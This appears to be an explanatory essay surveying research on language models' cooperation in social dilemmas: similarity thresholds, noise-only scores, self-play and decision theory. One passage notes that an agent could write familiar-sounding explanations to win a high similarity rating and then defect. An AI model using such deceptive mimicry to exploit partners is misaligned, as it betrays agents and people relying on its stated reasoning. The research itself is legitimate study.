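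In the language models' game, the threshold is b = 0.5. Most of the models that switched to full cooperation did so at somewhat higher similarity scores. The definition correctly predicts how they responded to new payoffs. If mutual cooperation earns 5 points and lone defection earns 6, the threshold falls to 0.2. With 10 and 11 points, it falls to 0.1. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it didn't noticeably change the models' behavior.

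The definition does less well with three players. In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally among the players, so a player who contributes loses 0.5 points and gains 0.5 for each other player who contributes. The threshold is again b = 0.5. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time at any score, and Claude Haiku never contributed. With b = 0.6, the others' contributions are worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.5 points a contributor loses, so the models had a reason to contribute, but most of them did not act on it. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the others contributes with probability 0.5, both do so only a quarter of the time, but contributing does not require both to do so, because each contribution adds the same amount.

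Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns 2 more than that price, and the other earns 2 less than it. If b is 0.45 and both charge 5, a seller who switches to 4 earns 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1 on average. Lowering the price by 1 also increases a seller's average earnings when both charge 4 or 3. When both charge 2, a seller who switches to 5 earns 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 on average, which is more than 2. No shared price is therefore stable, and choosing prices at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

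### What a partner does when it does not match

A similarity score of 60% can justify either cooperating or defecting, depending on what the agent assumes about the other 40%. Most models treated a partner that did not match as an independent rational player, which would defect. A few treated it as a player that would do the opposite of what they did. For each assumption, the table gives the expected points at 60% and the score above which cooperating is better.

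| Partner that does not match | Cooperate | Defect | Score needed in this game | Score needed in the twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.2 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Always cooperates | 2.0 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1.6 | 1.4 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Does the opposite | 1.2 | 1.8 | 75% | 50.05% |

The first three rows give the same threshold because the partner's act does not depend on the agent's own. In the last row, the score is the match probability q instead of b. In one answer at a score of 80%, Claude Haiku calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which are the values if the partner matches the agent's act with 80% probability and otherwise does the opposite. Two agents given the same score can therefore act differently even if both calculate correctly.

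Assuming that a partner with a low similarity score will do the opposite can be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 10 points if neither swerves. At a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight, and Gemini did so 30% of the time. The models reasoned that a completely different partner would not make the same choice. But if the partner sees the same score and reasons the same way, both go straight and crash.

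A similarity score of 100% doesn't determine whether agents cooperate either. GPT 5.4 mini argued that defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Claude Haiku sometimes reasoned the same way. Two agents who reason this way really are alike, and each earns 1 point. They can infer from the score that their acts will match, but not which act they will share. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal decision theorist would reject the similarity equilibrium, and offer it as a description of how models behave, not as a theory of how a rational agent should act.

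### Scores that carry no information

The case for cooperating also depends on whether the score helps predict the partner's choice. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a specific test that both agents had taken. The tests covered expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality, interests such as driving a bus, and decision theory. Kundu and colleagues also urged the models to consider how much the test mattered, but the models cooperated at roughly the same rates whichever test was named in the prompt.

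In two control conditions, the prompt explained that the score compared two series of coin tosses or die rolls, and that an outside process had produced them without using anything the agents wrote. Such a score is pure noise, but Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, though when it was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual, so its answers do not show whether it recognised that the score was noise.

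Even a genuine score can mislead an agent that treats it as b. On a test with two options per question, agents that answer at random agree about half the time. If two agents agree on 60% of such questions, and any answer that does not come from shared reasoning is a coin toss, then b is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. That is below the 0.5 threshold for cooperating in the points game. Agreement on past questions also may not carry over to an unfamiliar one, as with LukasM's two programs.

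Kundu and colleagues then had the five models play one another with real similarity scores. They calculated some scores from how often two models gave the same answers. For others, they showed one model the other's answers and explanations, but not its own, and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. The table gives the average payoffs, where 1 means both models always defect and 2 means both always cooperate.

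| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from a model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models rarely gave the same answers to the expert questions, so their calculated similarity scores were low and they defected. When they read one another's explanations, however, they rated one another as highly similar and mostly cooperated. Since they gave high ratings to models that answered very differently, their ratings are weak evidence of how a partner will act. An agent that learned to write familiar-sounding explanations might earn a high rating and then defect.

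### Working out similarity from experience

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes idealised agents that can judge from experience how similar their partners are, instead of relying on a score. An ordinary learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. An embedded agent also predicts its own actions, using hypotheses about a world that contains itself and the other agents, so learning about its own behaviour can change what it expects of others. Agents may be structurally similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to a task.

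Suppose an agent could learn this by playing the points game repeatedly, considering only the next round each time. It starts with a 10% probability that its partner always acts as it does, and a 90% probability that its partner cooperates at random half the time. Each round in which their acts match doubles the odds that the partner is similar, while a single mismatch would rule that out. The probability of a similar partner is 47% after three matches and 64% after four, so the agent begins to cooperate after the fourth.

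Noise slows this down. If each agent's finished act flips with probability 0.1, even a copy matches only 82% of the time, so a match multiplies the odds by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 instead of 2. A copy's act is also weaker evidence, since b is now 0.64, and the agent must be more than 78% sure that its partner is a copy before cooperating is the better choice. It therefore needs eight matches in a row. However, a mismatch now only reduces the odds to 36% of their previous value.

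*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that embedded agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, agents respond to their actual similarities. The difference matters because an agent that always defects may never learn what its partner would do if it cooperated, much as the agent in the $5 and $10 problem never learned the value of the $10.

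The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true one. This condition is hard to meet because the true hypothesis has to describe other agents that are also predicting that agent. The paper constructs idealised agents that meet the condition, but a real agent would have to approximate them.

*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents built on large pretrained models. In simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection, agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation. The researchers attribute this to each agent inferring from behaviour whether its partner is similar, then treating its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

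According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw full records of past play, either with each other or separately against the same other players. Such records are more relevant to the next choice than a personality test. But an agent can also learn other things about its partner from them, such as whether it forgives a defection, which makes the effect of similarity harder to isolate. A single score avoids that problem, but the agent learns very little from it about how the two are similar.

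### The same model or the same reasoning

Shared identity and shared reasoning usually go together, so an agent that cooperates with its copy might be responding to either. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play repeated public goods games and found that a model's contributions changed when it was told it was playing against itself. The change could come from a kind of loyalty to the same model, or from an expectation that the same model will make the same choice.

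In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because of shared identity or because they expect correlated choices. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, and varied whether the partner was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices did. Their apparent recognition of themselves therefore depended on the expected correlation, not on identity.

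This result fits evidential decision theory. The experiment does not show whether the models' choices would also depend, as they would under functional decision theory, on whether the correlation comes from a shared computation. Za and colleagues also found that an instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different models, perhaps because some associate rationality with defecting and others with reasoning about a shared choice.

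Further training can change which decision theory a model favours. The post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a language model that favoured causal decision theory more after playing against copies of itself during reinforcement learning. Private randomness may explain this. If two copies sample their answers independently, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and the defector gets the higher reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward, so it reinforces defection, just as exploration taught agents in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes.
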